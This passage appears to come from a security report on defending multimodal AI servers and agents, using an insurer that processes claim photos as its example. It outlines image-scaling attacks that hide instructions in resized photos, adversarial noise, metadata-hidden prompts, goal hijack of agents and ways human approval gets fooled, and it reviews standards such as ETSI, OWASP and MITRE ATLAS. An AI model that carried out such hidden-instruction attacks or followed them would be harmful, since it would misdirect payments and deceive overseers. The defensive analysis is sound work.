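One decoy is weak evidence of how long attackers usually take. But even if they took four times as long, the weekly schedule would be fast enough only 30 percent of the time.

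ETSI suggests combining automatic updates with a way to roll back and regression tests, which check that the new version still behaves like the old one. On a multimodal server, those tests need pictures as well as text, because a new version of an image library may resize photos slightly differently, which changes the model's input even if the model stays the same.

Operators can also turn off one kind of input until they can fix a flaw, as OX Security advised for video in vLLM. The insurer could prepare separate switches for links, video and sound so that night staff can use them without waiting for an engineer. For old systems that nobody can update, ETSI recommends stricter monitoring, a sandbox or a separate network.

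### Logins and network zones

Mirai spread because manufacturers relied on owners to change factory passwords. Since April 2024, British law has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices, which makes manufacturers responsible for password security. Operators of inference servers still have to set up authentication themselves, as vLLM and LMDeploy both accepted requests without a key by default.

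Requiring a key keeps strangers out as long as the server checks it before downloading or decoding anything. It does not stop a claimant with a valid login. It also does not stop a photo emailed by a garage, because the insurer's software sends it to the model using the insurer's key.

Network segmentation divides a company's network into zones so that an intruder in one zone cannot reach the others. It works against attacks that spread over connections a firewall can block. An attacker who takes over an inference server through its decoder still needs such connections to reach other systems, so the insurer could limit the damage by giving that server its own zone. Cameras belong in another zone, where they can send video and receive updates but cannot contact the claims database.

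A planted photo spreads through the search index, which employees in several network zones need for their work. A firewall that lets a claims handler search the archive also lets the photo through. To contain it, the insurer has to divide the data as well as the network, for example by keeping staff-controlled records in their own store.

### An account for each agent

Least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975, means giving each program or user only the access its task needs. This assumes that someone can list those needs in advance, which is easy for a payroll program that does the same things every month. An AI agent chooses its actions while it works, so its operator is tempted to grant every right the agent might use.

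ETSI advises operators to assess everything the model could do, not only what its designers intended. Its guide suggests listing every connected system and its permissions, and asking a security specialist what harm someone could do with them. This works for pictures, sound and text because the specialist does not have to predict how an attacker would get in.

In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, technology chief of the security company NormCyber, recommends giving each agent its own account, with permissions granted for a task rather than permanently. An agent that borrows an employee's login has all of that employee's rights, and the logs cannot show which of them acted. Cragg also advises setting limits in the systems that the agent connects to, not just in its instructions.

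The insurer could go further and have the agent read claimants' photos from an account that cannot make payments. A second account would make the payments. It would never open a photo, and would accept only a claim number and an amount below a limit. CaMeL enforces a stricter version of this separation within a single task.

### Knowing what is installed

A company can't patch software that it doesn't know it has. When researchers disclosed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, many companies spent weeks working out which of their programs contained the faulty logging library. Inventories tend to list machines and named programs, and a list of that kind could include OpenCV but miss the copy of FFmpeg inside it. For a system that reads media, the insurer's inventory would need to cover

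- decoders that come inside other packages
- models that accept images or sound, including those in use only for text
- every index of embeddings, with old versions and backups
- agents, with their accounts and tools.

Keren Katz, who co-leads OWASP's work on agent risks, says companies already face attacks on agents "often without realizing that agents are running in their environments" (OWASP, 2025). She works for Tenable, which sells tools for finding unmanaged systems. ETSI requires an inventory that also records how assets connect to each other. A claim number stored with each embedding would provide that link.

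### Keeping what the model received

Logs let an investigator reconstruct an event. A web server can record most of what it received in a line of text, but to investigate an image-scaling attack, the insurer has to be able to recover the reduced copy of the image. For a video, it has to be able to recover the chosen frames. If the customer sent a link, the insurer also has to keep the downloaded file, because the sender can later replace the picture at that address.

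Saving the resized copy as a JPEG changes pixel values and may destroy the evidence of computed noise. An uncompressed photo of 2576 × 1449 pixels takes up about 11 MB, so 10,000 photos a day would need about 41 terabytes a year. It is cheaper to keep the original and record the exact version and settings of the resizing software, so that an investigator can recreate the copy.

Keeping full logs conflicts with privacy. For a chatbot, ETSI advises logging details such as times and session numbers, but not whole prompts unless they are anonymised or necessary. Claim photos show faces, number plates and homes, but the insurer has to keep most of them as evidence anyway. A log with restricted access and a deletion date would therefore add less exposure than it would for a company that otherwise stores no pictures.

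Cragg recommends recording an agent's actions at the system level, in a store the agent can't alter, and comparing them with the agent's own report. Someone also has to read the records. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI missed this year's break-ins by its agents even though it "had all the logs". If a company uses a model to read the records, the attacker's picture reaches that model too, so it should have no tools.

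### Approval by someone who sees a different picture

Companies have long required two people to approve a large payment. The rule assumes that the approver sees the same evidence as the requester and has time to examine it. Image-scaling attacks hide content that appears only when an image is shrunk for the model, so they undermine the rule unless the approver sees the shrunken copy. Even that copy won't reveal noise computed to mislead the model or a skilfully edited photo, because both look ordinary at any size.

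The insurer can still ask the employee to check the result. If the screen shows that the model classified the door as crushed, anyone can compare that with the photo without knowing how an attack works. The screen should take the amount and the recipient from the payment request itself, because a misled agent may also write a misleading summary. OWASP's list of agent risks includes human-agent trust exploitation, which Auth0 describes as using an agent's persuasive, humanlike manner to push people into unsafe actions.

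*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists other ways approval can fail. A button labelled "Update customer record" may directly change a live database. Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time, so an attacker can submit one on a Friday evening. The team used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, which an expert then reviewed. The list is therefore useful for deciding what to check, but it doesn't show how often these threats occur.

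Time also limits human approval. If the agent sends 300 payments a day for approval and a proper check takes two minutes, the checks take ten hours. An employee with an eight-hour day will start approving payments without checking them properly. If only the 30 largest or most unusual payments need approval, the checks take an hour.

### Why content inspection is the weak spot

Antivirus programs mainly compare files with known malicious ones. Web application firewalls search requests for text typical of attacks such as SQL injection. Data-loss filters scan outgoing messages for data such as card numbers. All three work best when an attack or a secret keeps a recognisable form, which for the firewalls and data-loss filters is mostly text.

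An instruction in a photo can be worded in countless ways, and its letters exist only as pixels. Natanzi and Tang point out that even in typed text, attackers get past word filters by changing the script, spacing or language. Some older systems converted pictures and speech to text first, which gave filters text to check. According to NVIDIA, newer models process image and audio tokens directly, so a transcript exists only if the company using the model makes one for the filter.

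The firewall also inspects requests in the wrong place, at the edge of the network, before the server shrinks the photo and the hidden lettering appears. If the request contains a link to the photo, the firewall can inspect only the address. An image filter has to run beside the model, on the copy the model will receive.

Outbound data causes similar problems. A data-loss filter can recognise card numbers quite reliably, because the last digit is a checksum that only one random number in ten satisfies. A photo of the card contains no text digits for the filter to check. Embeddings also contain no pattern it can match, so someone could export a whole index of them past a filter that would have stopped a single medical report.

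Inspection still has some use. Antivirus can stop known files that attack decoders, and text recognition with a filter catches crude printed commands. A detector that is also an AI model adds less protection than its test results suggest. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025) warns that such detectors may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Suppose the detector misses 20 percent of attacks and the model, without a detector, follows 5 percent. If the failures are independent, 1 percent of attacks succeed, but if every attack that misleads the model also gets past the detector, the rate stays at 5 percent.

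| Practice | What it assumes | When a model reads media | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated decoders | The program needs little access | True | Carries over |
| Patching | The fix arrives before the attack | Often false, so each input type needs an off switch | Carries over with changes |
| Authentication by default | Attackers have no valid login | True of strangers, not of customers | Carries over |
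| Network segmentation | Harm travels over connections a firewall can refuse | True of a hijacked server, not of a planted photo | Carries over with changes |
| Least privilege, separate accounts | Someone can list a program's needs in advance | False for agents, so permissions have to follow the task | Carries over with changes |
| Asset inventory | Assets are machines and named programs | Incomplete without bundled decoders, embeddings and agents | Carries over with changes |
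| Logging | The log shows what the program received | True only if the company can recover the converted media | Carries over with changes |
| Human approval | The approver sees the same evidence | False after resizing or frame selection | Carries over with changes |
| Content inspection | Attacks and secrets have a recognisable form, mostly text | False | Fails |

### What the standards ask for

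ETSI's standard contains most of the practices in this table. ETSI published it as TS 104 223 in April 2025, with 13 principles and 72 provisions, and reissued it that December as a European Standard, EN 304 223. It requires operators to limit an AI system's permissions to what it needs, keep an inventory, and log user and system actions. It recommends, but does not require, that people be able to oversee the system.

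The standard contains very little about media. Its provisions mention multimodal models only once, requiring the developer to manage the risk of unused input types when a company uses such a model for only one. No provision names images, audio or embeddings. The provision on unused inputs helps a company with a text chatbot more than the insurer, which bought its model to read pictures.

OWASP (2026) released its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the list treats instructions hidden in images, audio or video as an increasingly practical and mostly undefended attack route. Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings are one of the list's ten categories, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

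Prompt injection is first on that list despite few recorded incidents. According to Invicti, the list's compilers attribute the low count partly to companies' defences. This is hard to check, because the count would also be low if criminals rarely tried prompt injection or victims rarely noticed it.

OWASP's December 2025 list of AI agent risks groups them by what goes wrong with the agent. Its first entry, goal hijack, covers any malicious content that changes an agent's objectives, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. This includes a photo that does so, although the category doesn't mention photos.

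NIST gives the broadest design advice. In its taxonomy, it notes that generative models combine the data and instruction channels, and suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to attackers will produce malicious output. The taxonomy covers several kinds of data and briefly discusses attacks that combine image, text and audio, as CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* notes. NIST also writes profiles, which apply its general risk guidance to a particular field. Its 2024 profile for generative AI covers images mainly as model output, such as deepfakes. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to AI Security Platform's newsletter.

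MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI, is the most specific about media. Its entry *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* lists instructions hidden in an image's pixels, a photo's metadata and an audio file's tags. Hiding instructions in metadata works only if the software passes the metadata to the model, which Anthropic's software does not do for Claude.

This entry is hard to reconcile with a comparison in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025). The report rates multimodal coverage as "No" for ATLAS and OWASP and "Partial" for NIST, and gives Cisco's own framework a "Yes" in all seven rows of the table. "Partial" would be fairer for ATLAS and OWASP too, based on their current texts.

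Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's work on agents scored highest, at 65.3 percent. That figure seems to be a share of the maximum on a scale from 1 to 3. If so, a framework with no coverage at all would still score 33 percent, and 65.3 percent overstates how much OWASP's work covers.

### Where teams struggle

Standards leave each company to work out which threats apply to it, usually through threat modelling. A team diagrams how data moves through its system, then checks each point against a list of what could go wrong. The best-known list, Microsoft's STRIDE, has six categories, including tampering and denial of service.

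Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three newer methods on a small German company's system that reads customers' emails and attached PDFs and writes market reports. Its input resembles the estimates that garages send to the insurer. The team compared each method's results with OWASP's 2025 list and marked the embeddings category as not applicable.

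Of the nine remaining categories, two methods found threats in four and the third in three. The weakest method, which builds on STRIDE, missed prompt injection. None of the three found a threat in the supply chain or from excessive agency. Those are serious gaps for the insurer, because the supply chain brought the vulnerable decoder into vLLM, and excessive agency turns a misread photo into a payment. The company's system mostly writes reports, so its agents may have had less power to misuse. But none of the methods could represent outside software components, so they would probably miss a bundled decoder in other systems too.

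Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred the only method with its own software tool, and rated all three lowest at finding threats that involve people's behaviour. One developer wrote of data leaks through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". These are first impressions from a single company, and none of the seven had applied the methods themselves.

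The developers asked for templates, a short training session and integration with their existing task tracker. A template for media would need more detail than the study's diagram, which has one arrow for all email attachments. The insurer's version could show the uploaded photo, the resized copy and the embedding as separate flows, because different people can tamper with or steal each one.
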